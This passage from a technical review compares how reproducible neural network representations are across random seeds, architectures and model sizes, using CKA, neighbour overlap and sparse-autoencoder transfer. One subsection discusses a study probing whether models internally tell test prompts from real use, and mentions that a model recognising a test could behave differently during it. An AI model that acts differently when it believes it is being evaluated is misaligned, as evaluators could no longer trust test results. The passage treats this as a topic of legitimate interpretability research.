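Some of the disagreement with Bali and colleagues may still be real. BERT reads a sentence in both directions and learns by filling in missing words, so its heads have different work to do from heads that can look only backwards. Its residual stream also behaves differently, because BERT normalises after each addition:

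x′ = Norm(x + Attention(x))

GPT-2 normalises only the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads, not the running sum itself. An idealised calculation shows how much this could matter. If every update in BERT is as long as the current stream and at right angles to it, the original token vector's share of the squared length halves at each of the 24 sublayers, ending at about one part in 17 million. If a GPT-style stream receives 24 updates at right angles to it, each as long as the original token vector, that vector's share falls only to one part in 25. Trained models don't follow these ratios, but content that all seeds receive from the input could plausibly last longer in a GPT-style stream, and so keep its deep layers more alike across seeds.

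A flexible nonlinear map can undo uneven stretching that would lower CKA, so it should make hidden states look more similar than they do under CKA. Averaging over tokens also removes many differences at individual positions.

The way heads were matched could explain more of the difference. Bali's team paired each head with the single most similar head in a retrained model. Ren and colleagues report aligning the models before comparing attention weights, but do not say how they treated individual heads. If their alignment network could combine all the heads in a layer, two models would score as similar even when one uses two heads for what the other does with one, although the cosine between individual attention patterns would be low.

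The BERT study is therefore weak evidence against the GPT-style result. Its claim that attention is the more stable part depends on comparing numbers in different units. The opposite claim has the same problem, since it depends on comparing a cosine with a CKA score.

### Attention and MLP updates on one scale

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) used the same measure for both kinds of sublayer. They trained tiny GPT-style transformers on strings from artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that build a string by repeatedly expanding symbols. One grammar generates simplified Python code, for example by expanding "statement" into a condition followed by a block. They trained each model 30 times with different random seeds, giving 435 pairs, and computed linear CKA between the outputs of corresponding sublayers over every token in the evaluation set. The table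 shows the averages for models trained from scratch.

| Grammar and model | Attention updates | MLP updates |
|---|---|---|
| Python-like, 2 layers, width 20 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.54 |
| Python-like, 4 layers, width 8 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Smaller grammar, 2 layers, width 6 | 0.21 | 0.31–0.32 |

Attention updates matched less well than MLP updates in every case. The order of the heads cannot explain this, because the researchers compared the attention sublayer's combined output. The result therefore complements the cosine scores of Bali and colleagues, who had to match each head with a counterpart.

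The low scores may still overstate how similar the attention sublayers are. The Python-like grammar has only about 60 different tokens. If two models gave every token type an unrelated random vector of width 20, and all types were equally common, linear CKA would be about 20/(59 + 20), or 0.25, which is almost exactly the score for attention in the two-layer models. For a width of 8, it would be 0.12, about half the score for the four-layer models. These figures are only rough guides, because real updates depend on context and vary along fewer directions, and some tokens are much more common than others. A shuffle that reassigned whole token types would give a proper baseline, but the paper doesn't include one.

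Token identity could also explain part of the gap between MLP and attention sublayers. An MLP works on one position at a time, so its output probably depends heavily on the token there, which is the same for every seed. An attention sublayer mixes information from several positions, and seeds can differ in how they mix it.

Schulz and colleagues mainly studied whether early training on part of a grammar changes the final model. This early training made the attention updates of different seeds more alike. In the four-layer models, average CKA rose from 0.249 to 0.323, an increase of 30% (the paper's table gives 8.3%, which doesn't match its own values). The MLP scores changed by a few per cent at most on this grammar. The similarity of attention updates across seeds evidently depends on the order of the training data as well as the architecture.

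The amount of training on a simple language can matter even more. After two passes of training on only part of the smaller grammar, the scores on those strings were 0.248 for attention and 0.543 for MLPs. After four passes, they were 0.593 and 0.944. So a low attention score in one experiment doesn't prove that attention is inherently hard to reproduce.

The researchers did not measure the residual stream, so this study can't show whether it is more stable than the updates. It does show that attention and MLP updates differ in reproducibility when measured on the same scale, although these models are thousands of times smaller than GPT-2 small.

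### Heads that recur in different layers

In the Pythia family, the evidence concerns heads with a particular function. Trott scored each head by how much attention it gives to the immediately preceding token, averaged over a text of n tokens:

R = 1/(n − 1) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,i−1}

He followed the strongest such head in 36 Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten English stories. In nearly every model, the head emerged around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention against training step had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

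Curves that all start low and end high tend to correlate strongly, but a correlation of 0.99 is still informative, because two curves that jumped from zero to their maximum one checkpoint apart would correlate at only about 0.87 over Trott's 16 checkpoints. But only four of those checkpoints came after step 1,000, so seeds could have differed later in training without much effect on the correlation.

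The positions of the heads varied more across seeds. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* examines heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". The head that attended most strongly to the deciding word was also in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Attention to that word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

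This one-layer difference would lower a head's stability score if the score allowed matches only within the same layer. It can't fully explain the GPT-style result, since the dip in the middle layers remained when Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer.

Both Pythia studies also judge the heads in the retrained models by where they attend, so it is unclear whether the heads affect the output in the same way. *Start Making Sense(s)* disabled two of the heads in the main 14-million-parameter model by setting their query and key matrices to zero. The model became worse at distinguishing word meanings, and the loss was larger than when other heads in the same layer were disabled. The paper does not report this test for the other seeds.

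### Unusual runs and averages over seeds

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It examined task performance, internal representations and changes in the weights during training, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, "with some exceptions".

The exceptions matter when averaging a similarity score over pairs of models. With ten seeds, a single unusual run belongs to nine of the 45 pairs. If ordinary pairs score 0.90 and pairs with the unusual run score 0.40, the average is 0.80, the same as if every pair were moderately different. With only five models, as in the GPT-2 small experiments of Bali and colleagues, one unusual run belongs to four of the ten pairs and would lower the average to 0.70. Publishing the scores for individual pairs would make such a run easy to spot.

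The Pythia runs also differ in more than their starting weights. *PolyPythias* refers to runs with different data orders, although *Start Making Sense(s)* describes them as sharing an identical sequence of training batches. A difference between two seeds could therefore come from the starting weights or the data order.

### Similar layer maps and different activations

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, report much higher agreement between seeds, but for a different quantity. They trained 14-layer models with 254 million parameters on ordinary text. Some models started from random weights, and others first learned from symbolic data such as logical derivations. For each model, they computed linear CKA between every pair of layers, using the hidden state of each text's last token. The resulting map of 91 distinct values shows which layers resemble each other.

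To check the effect of the seed, the researchers did three training runs of each kind on 10 billion tokens and compared the maps. The average correlation between maps was between 0.993 and 0.996, depending on the kind of training, and individual values differed by 0.014 to 0.020 on average. They conclude that the models' organisation by layer is stable at this stage of training.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but it does not show that the activations match. Suppose the second model represents every text exactly as the first represents some other text, and the mismatch is the same in every layer. If X_i holds the first model's activations at layer i, and P is a matrix that reorders the texts, the second model's activations are PX_i. Reordering two Gram matrices in the same way does not change their inner product, so

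CKA(PX_i, PX_j) = CKA(X_i, X_j)

The two maps are identical, so their correlation is 1. But CKA between the models at the same layer, CKA(X_i, PX_i), is only as high as it would be for shuffled inputs. Cheng and colleagues never compare the activations of one seed with those of another, so their check gives the same result here as it would if the two models represented every text alike.

Maps of this kind can also correlate highly without having similar values, because neighbouring layers of a transformer usually resemble each other more than distant ones. If CKA fell by 0.02 per layer in one model and by 0.06 per layer in another, the maps would still correlate perfectly. The small average differences are better evidence that the maps agree.

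Cheng and colleagues computed CKA directly between a model trained only on text and models first trained on symbolic data. The model that started with logic was less similar to the text-only model, especially in the middle layers. They attribute this to the logical training, but they used only one run of each kind. Without a CKA score between two text-only models trained from different seeds, it is hard to know how much of the difference would have appeared without the logical training.

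### Retraining as a yardstick

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) includes this kind of reference score. The researchers compared two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network that read one token at a time and update an internal state after each. They trained each architecture with eight random seeds on five synthetic tasks, including modular arithmetic and retrieving stored associations, and computed CKA between layers within and across architectures.

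One task, Dyck2, involves correctly nested brackets. On a normalised index of convergence, the two recurrent architectures scored 0.90 with each other but 0.55 to 0.68 with the transformer. The recurrent networks performed substantially better than the transformer under the fixed training settings, so the lower scores may partly reflect differences in how well the networks had learned the tasks.

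A more serious problem for CKA is that similarity between architectures remained moderate even when all the models performed near chance. The researchers suggest that the models shared crude strategies or that the scores reflected the structure of the data. The same could be true of retrained models. High CKA between two residual streams doesn't establish that the models learned to do a task the same way. Scores from models that failed to learn the task would show how much similarity to expect without a shared solution.

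The table sets these results beside the GPT-style experiment.

| Study | Models and seeds | Site | Measure | Streams or heads more stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | GPT-style, 5 or 50 per configuration | Stream after attention; attention patterns | RBF CKA; cosine with best-matching head | Streams, but on different scales |
| Ren and colleagues | BERT, 25 | Sentence averages of hidden states; attention weights | L2 distance after alignment | Attention, but in different units |
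| Schulz and colleagues | Tiny transformers, 30 | Attention and MLP updates | Linear CKA | Unknown for streams; MLP updates more stable than attention updates |
| Trott | Pythia, 9 at each of four sizes | Attention patterns | Attention to previous token | Unknown for streams; heads more consistent in timing than in position |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* | Pythia 14M, 9 | Attention patterns | Attention to the word that settles a meaning | Unknown for streams; heads more consistent in timing than in position |
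| *PolyPythias* | Pythia, 10 at each of five sizes | Representations and weights | Several, including task performance | No ranking; training largely stable, with exceptions |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14-layer transformers, 3 | Hidden state of last token | Correlation between layer maps | Unknown for heads; layer maps of the stream agree closely |
| *Cross-Architecture CKA* | Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs, 8 | Layer activations | CKA with reference scores from other seeds | No ranking; agreement depends on the task |

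## Comparisons across model sizes

CKA can compare models of different widths directly. Differences in depth are harder to handle, because a 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have no obvious pairing of layers.

The usual approach is to pair layers by relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers. Layer ℓ of a model with L₁ layers is paired with the layer closest to ℓL₂/L₁ in a model with L₂ layers, so layer 6 of 12 is paired with layer 16 of 32. This assumes that the deeper model goes through the same stages as the shallower one but spreads them over more layers. Pairing layers by absolute position instead assumes that the deeper model does its extra computation in its last layers. Searching all pairs for the best match needs neither assumption, but it raises the score expected by chance.

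Early evidence that layers correspond by relative depth came from image networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that when they made a network deeper, the new layers were in effect inserted between the old ones. Networks also became more similar to each other as they got wider, and this similarity leveled off first in the early layers. The exception to this orderly pattern was a network eight times the original depth, in which more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's.

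### Block structure in large image networks

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* followed up on this oddity with ResNets trained on small photographs. The networks had up to 224 layers or up to ten times the standard width, and the researchers trained each design from ten seeds. They computed linear CKA between every pair of layers in a network. In the largest networks, many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. These layers formed a bright square on the map of CKA scores, which the researchers called a block structure.

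The block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers trained on fewer photographs, narrower networks developed it too. The layers inside the block seemed to do little for the task. Linear probes were hardly more accurate from one layer of the block to the next, and removing parts of the network's middle stage barely reduced its accuracy.

Networks without a block structure had similar representations across seeds and architectures, with matching layers at roughly the same relative depth. In the large networks, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar between seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Judged by CKA alone, the largest networks appeared to have learned something different in every run.

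The explanation begins with the first principal component, which held most of the variance in the block's layers. When one component dominates both representations, the spectral form of linear CKA reduces to

CKA ≈ (u₁·v₁)²

where u₁ and v₁ list the inputs' positions along each model's first component. Removing this component nearly eliminated the block structure. The score therefore depended on which images had large values in u₁ and v₁.

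In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that a small group of images had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a copy trained with another seed. To check whether colour was responsible, the researchers replaced each image with a plain frame in the colour of its top left pixel. Plain blue frames activated the first network even more strongly than the original photographs, while plain white frames had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers left out the 10% of test images with the largest values, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

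Suppose two networks each give one very large value to a tenth of the images and almost nothing to the rest, with no overlap between the two sets of high-value images. The correlation between u₁ and v₁ is then −0.1/0.9, so CKA is about 0.01, however similarly the networks represent the other 80% of the images. A low CKA score between large networks can therefore result from differences on a few inputs.

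Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the block structure by randomly altering the colours of training images, and removed it by penalising the first principal component, without harming accuracy on new images. The block structure appeared early in training, but the images that dominated it kept changing.

These results do not apply directly to language models, which usually train on far more data, but massive activations cause a similar problem there. In the image networks, the dominant inputs differed between seeds, which lowered CKA. In language models, the dominant input is often the first token of every text, which can raise CKA between otherwise unrelated models. If either effect varies with model size, CKA will too, even if the models' representations of most inputs are equally similar at every size.

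### Similar neighbours at similar depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. The researchers used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap instead of CKA. For each of 2,048 web texts, they took the last token's vector at the end of every layer and found the ten other texts with the closest vectors. The score for two layers is the average fraction of these neighbours they share, which would be 10/2,047, or about 0.005, for unrelated layers.

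In one example, seven of the ten neighbours of an article about ice climbing were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. In layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different from those in layer 10, and six of them were also among the ten neighbours in layer 40 of the Gemma model. The neighbours in these later layers had no obvious feature in common.

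Wolfram and Schein arranged the scores for each pair of models in a grid, with one model's layers along each side. High scores ran along the diagonal, meaning that layers at corresponding depths of different models had more similar neighbours than layers at different depths. The best-matching layers were always close to the same relative depth. Middle layers matched about as well as early and late ones, whereas the attention heads in the experiment of Bali and others were least stable in the middle.

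The researchers tested whether the diagonal pattern was statistically significant in every pair of models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the scores in a grid are not independent. The researchers therefore cut each grid into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks and reassembled randomly chosen blocks into new grids, which kept the local similarity but scrambled the overall pattern. In every pair, the average score was higher near the diagonal than elsewhere, and the largest p-value was 0.005.

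This test is strict for models of equal depth but loose for models of very different depths, because its definition of "near the diagonal" widens with the difference in depth. For two 32-layer models, it covers 32 of 1,024 layer pairs, or 3%. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, it covers 49 of the larger model's 80 layers for each layer of the smaller model, or 61% of all pairs. A significant result for the second pair of models mainly shows that the early layers of one model don't match the late layers of the other.

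The grid for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers) also shows that layers at the same relative depth do not always correspond. The early layers match almost one to one, while the middle layers of the larger model match far fewer layers in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein describe a one-to-one match over roughly the first 15 to 20 layers as typical. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral but only a fifth of the way through Llama, so pairing layers strictly by relative depth would match Mistral's layer 16 with Llama's layer 40 and could make the models look less alike than they are. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a certain number of layers to parse its input, and that smaller models use fewer layers for the more abstract processing in the middle.

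Several controls help to interpret the diagonal:

- With random strings of 100 characters as inputs, layers of different models still agreed on many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so they all resembled one another, and middle layers did not match between models. The diagonal therefore isn't an automatic product of the architecture.
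- When one model read English book passages and the other read German translations of them, a weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers matched best.
- Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on web text. On prompts that test instruction following, their late layers were much less similar.
- The diagonal was present for every neighbourhood size they tried, including k = 1.

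The pool includes several models alongside their instruction-tuned versions, so some pairs were not trained independently. The pattern still holds across companies and architectures. The choice of measure may matter, since Wolfram and Schein note that some earlier comparisons of language models that used other measures found no diagonal.

### A property that moves with size

The layers of two models can match at similar relative depths overall even if the models represent a particular property at different depths. One such property is whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. This property matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked in each of 11 models for the layer where this distinction is easiest to read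 from the residual stream.

Manek built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts with contrasting answers attached. The probe is the average activation at the answer token for answers labelled "evaluation" minus the average for answers labelled "deployment". Manek then scored new prompts by projecting the activation at every token onto this direction and averaging the results. Manek measured success with AUROC, the probability that the scores rank a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

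| Model | Highest AUROC | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
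| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 |

Manek concludes that the best layer for probing moves from late to early as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models get larger. The smallest Qwen model is an exception, and the two Llama models show no shift. In Gemma 2, the shift depends only on the 27-billion-parameter model. Its best AUROC is 0.586, which is close to chance, especially since it is the highest score from 46 layers, so it is uncertain which layer is best. Even a strong probe can lack a clear best layer if it works about equally well at many depths.

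The Qwen result is clearer, but it may not reflect a change in how the models process context. Manek takes activations before the attention sublayer and numbers layers from 1, so a relative depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen 14B model is the first layer. The stream there contains only the vectors of the individual tokens. A probe at this layer can detect which words a prompt contains but not how they fit together. The probe direction would come only from the vectors of the answer tokens, such as "A" and "B". Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier, but word choice could explain a peak at this layer. A baseline that used only word counts would help separate the two explanations.

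If the shift is real, it is still compatible with the diagonal pattern. Neighbour overlap depends on everything that affects the distances between texts, and one direction with little variance hardly changes those distances. But the shift would mean that a developer could not assume a probe for a given property will work best at the same relative depth in a larger model.

### How early a training run settles

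Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared how soon the layers of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, come to resemble their final state. At intervals during training, they computed linear CKA between each sublayer's current updates and its updates at the end of training, then averaged over layers.

By 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.7 for attention updates and 0.8 for MLP updates, while the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models scored around 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size, and the larger models scored higher on average because more of their later layers also settled early.

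These scores compare each model's sublayer updates only with its own final ones, so they do not show that a large model resembles a small one, or that large refits resemble each other more than small refits do. Two runs could both settle early, and so score highly, even if their representations had nothing in common.

Even as a finding about training speed, the result has other possible causes. The Pythia developers used lower learning rates for larger models, which would keep a large model closer to its earlier state. Greater width may also raise CKA. On 10,000 tokens, two unrelated sets of activations with equal variance in all directions would have a CKA of about 0.05 at the smallest model's width (512) and 0.20 at the largest model's width (2,560).

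Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest that the difference relates to how many directions each sublayer can write to. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream and divided it by the number of dimensions. Effective rank is high when a matrix acts with similar strength along many directions. This fraction was slightly higher in larger models and stabilised early, while in smaller ones it kept falling. Layers with a higher fraction tended to settle sooner, though the researchers stress that this is only a correlation.

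The representations of a small and a large model may stabilize at different points in training, so a low CKA between them at the same early step could reflect this difference in timing. Final checkpoints are safer to compare, although small models may still be changing late in training.

### Whether larger models are more alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data, objective or type of input. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality. Much of the later dispute concerns the evidence from comparing language models with vision models. In these comparisons, researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then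 check whether images with similar representations in the vision model have captions with similar representations in the language model.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison for 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. As in the original work, they took the highest score across all pairs of layers. Model widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, so chance scores varied greatly. The researchers corrected for this with permutation calibration, repeating the whole search over layers on shuffled image-caption pairs.

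They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap and about 0.87 for CKNNA, a hybrid of CKA and neighbour overlap. CKA with an RBF kernel narrow enough to compare only nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

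The results for video were similar. Neighbour overlap between language and video models rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend.

Shi and colleagues accept that calibration removes much of the CKA trend, but question whether this shows that models fail to converge in their overall geometry. Their objection concerns the highest score over layers. CKA's chance score rises with effective dimension, so after shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the models match best before shuffling. A rise in the chance score in one part of a model can therefore cancel a real rise in similarity in another part.

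For example, suppose a small language model reaches a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model at its best layer, and a larger one reaches 0.36. The chance score at both of those layers is 0.05. But each model has another layer with a higher chance score, 0.10 in the small model and 0.22 in the large one. Calibrating the best layers on their own gives about 0.26 for the small model and 0.33 for the large one. Calibrating the maximum over layers gives 0.22 and 0.18, so the order of the models reverses although their representations are the same. With nearest-neighbour overlap, the order cannot reverse this way unless the scores are very close, because the chance score is the same for every layer.

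The researchers tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means CKA rises with every increase in size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Language models | Sizes | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the maximum over layers |
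|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the calibration threshold closely followed the highest chance score of any layer pair, which the researchers could calculate from each model separately. Calibration removed or reversed the trend in raw CKA wherever this chance score grew at least as fast as the raw CKA. It changed the trends for neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06.

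The researchers preregistered the Pythia test, recording their prediction and the rule for judging it before computing the scores. They predicted that calibration would lower the CKA trend by at least 0.10. It fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, so the prediction was not confirmed. Raw CKA had grown by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold had grown by only 0.0063. Given the raw scores, the predicted thresholds were accurate enough to forecast the order of calibrated scores in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 forecasts were correct. The test therefore supports their account of how calibration works, but it also shows that chance scores alone are not enough to predict whether a trend will survive calibration.

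When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, and three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. Width and depth also increase together as the models in these families get larger.

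Two of their results make it less likely that taking the maximum over layers is the whole explanation. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted that it would not. How extreme activations were handled also mattered, even at a fixed layer. Huh and colleagues had clipped the largest values before scaling each vector to unit length. With that procedure, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average chance score. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92. The claims that CKA and neighbour overlap rise with size therefore both depend on how a few large values are handled.

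Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and others had found that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on large test sets. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept ten neighbours for each, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. This is partly because the ten nearest images lie closer together in a larger set, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Relative to chance, overlap rose from about twice the chance score to about 14 times.

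### Agreement between language models

All these size trends come from comparisons between language models and vision models. A caption leaves out most of what is in an image, so the two models receive different information. Two language models can receive the same text, and their similarity could rise, fall or stay the same with size, regardless of the trend between language and vision models.

A direct test would compare small and large language models trained on the same data, with several seeds at each size. Comparing small models trained with different seeds would show how much similarity to expect between models of the same size, and repeating this with large models would show whether that baseline changes with size. Using debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance would avoid the main problems above. The Pythia models are suitable because several sizes have multiple seeds.

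Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap in four pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed in their seed, using the same growing test sets. As the number of inputs rose, the overlap hardly changed in these pairs, but it fell moderately between different vision models and steeply between vision and language models. The retrained models' representations evidently match on fine distinctions between texts about as well as on coarse ones, which is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a high score on one small test set would be.

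In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) report that the representations of different language models match less closely on fine distinctions between inputs. "Scale" in the title refers to the distance between inputs, not model size. They compared the second-to-last layers of 16 models, including versions of GPT-2 and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using representational similarity analysis with rank correlation. They then gave more weight to pairs of inputs that are close together in either model, without changing the ranks.

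The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, about 0.31 for pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% to the other, and only 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%. So the models place broadly the same sentences far apart, but differ much more in how they order the close ones.

Some of this fall would occur even if the models disagreed equally at every distance. Distances vary little among close pairs, so the same amount of disagreement lowers the correlation more. For instance, if two models' distances followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.53, the correlation among the 0.5% of pairs closest in one model would be only about 0.18. Wu and Khosla construct examples in which their measure rises in small neighbourhoods, so the fall is not inevitable, but these examples do not remove the effect of the narrower range of distances.

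Wu and Khosla's result does not necessarily contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, which holds that models converge in small neighbourhoods as they become more capable. Wu and Khosla compare near and distant sentences within the same pairs of models, and agreement on neighbours could grow with capability while remaining lower than agreement on the overall layout. Neighbour overlap also measures only which texts are close, whereas Wu and Khosla measure the order of the distances between them. The models Wolfram and Schein studied could therefore share many neighbours and still rank them differently by distance.

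Wu and Khosla also grouped sentences by linguistic properties instead of by distance. Among sentences with the same meaning in different words, the average correlation between models was 0.50, close to the 0.48 for a varied set. Among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, it fell to 0.33. A comparison of model sizes could therefore give different results on similar sentences than on ordinary web text, even with the same models, layers and measure.

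## Whether parts can be exchanged between similar models

CKA and related scores compare activations recorded from two models without changing either model. They cannot show whether a tool built for one model would work in the other, or whether one model could use the other's activations. To test this, researchers have to move something between the models, or intervene inside them, and measure the effect.

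### Moving a sparse autoencoder between seeds

Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into recognisable features. This is a small network that learns from activations at one site in one model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions that belong to the active features:

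f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Explained variance measures how close the reconstruction x̂ comes to x:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the activations but is unrelated to them scores −1.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an unreviewed preprint from May 2026, the independent researcher Jordan McCann tests whether an autoencoder trained on one seed works on another. McCann used nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model (stream width 512) and several seeds of a two-layer toy model with 104,000 parameters (width 64). The toy models take strings of nested brackets as input and output the nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far.

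The transfer failed without correction. On Pythia, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven residual-stream sites, and was negative from the output of the third layer onwards. McCann then used Procrustes alignment on one batch of activations to find the best rotation from the second model's stream to the first's. Without retraining, the same autoencoder explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance in the rotated activations.

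CKA cannot detect the difference between these two situations, because rotating a stream leaves CKA unchanged. But the autoencoder computes each feature from the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction w. For a rotated activation Rx,

w · Rx = (Rᵀw) · x

so the encoder in effect reads the original activation along Rᵀw instead of w. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between those two directions is typically about 0.04 in size, and the feature measures something nearly unrelated.

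| | Toy models | Pythia, 70M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at all internal sites | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature correlation without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Feature correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Distance of rotation from identity (random rotation) | 9.4 to 10.7 (11.31) | 31.99 (32.00) |

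The toy results in the table come from seeds that shared fixed input and output matrices. Five more toy models that shared no matrices gave similar reconstructions after rotation (0.965 to 0.987).

### Whether the rotation is random

The last row of the table concerns the rotations themselves. For a rotation R of d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

The trace of a uniformly random rotation is close to zero, so its distance from the identity matrix I should be about √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations were also spread around the unit circle as evenly as those of random ones. McCann concludes that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones.

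A rotation can easily pass these two tests without being random. A cyclic shift, which moves every coordinate along by one place, is exactly 32 from the identity and has evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann ruled out simple reorderings like this by finding the permutation closest to each fitted rotation, which was 29.6 away on average. For a random rotation, the closest permutation would be at least about 29.8 away. The gap is small but larger than the reported variation, and it could mean that a few axes in one model, such as the outlier coordinates, map almost directly onto single axes in the other.

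A random-looking rotation is also little evidence of how similar two models are. Procrustes alignment returns a rotation for any two sets of activations, and the rotation would usually look just as random if the sets were unrelated. The result does confirm that the coordinates of different seeds don't correspond by index. Evidence that the streams share content has to come from how well the rotated activations work in the other model.

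### How much the rotation restores

The high explained variance after rotation overstates the agreement between seeds. McCann also gave the toy autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher. So the autoencoder can score well on vectors that vary along the right directions by the right amounts, even if they belong to the wrong inputs. The result does show some agreement, because Procrustes alignment can line up the largest directions only if the seeds place inputs similarly along them. But directions with little variance hardly affect the score, which is also a weakness of CKA. McCann reports no noise baseline for Pythia and does not mention testing the rotation on text outside the batch used to fit it.

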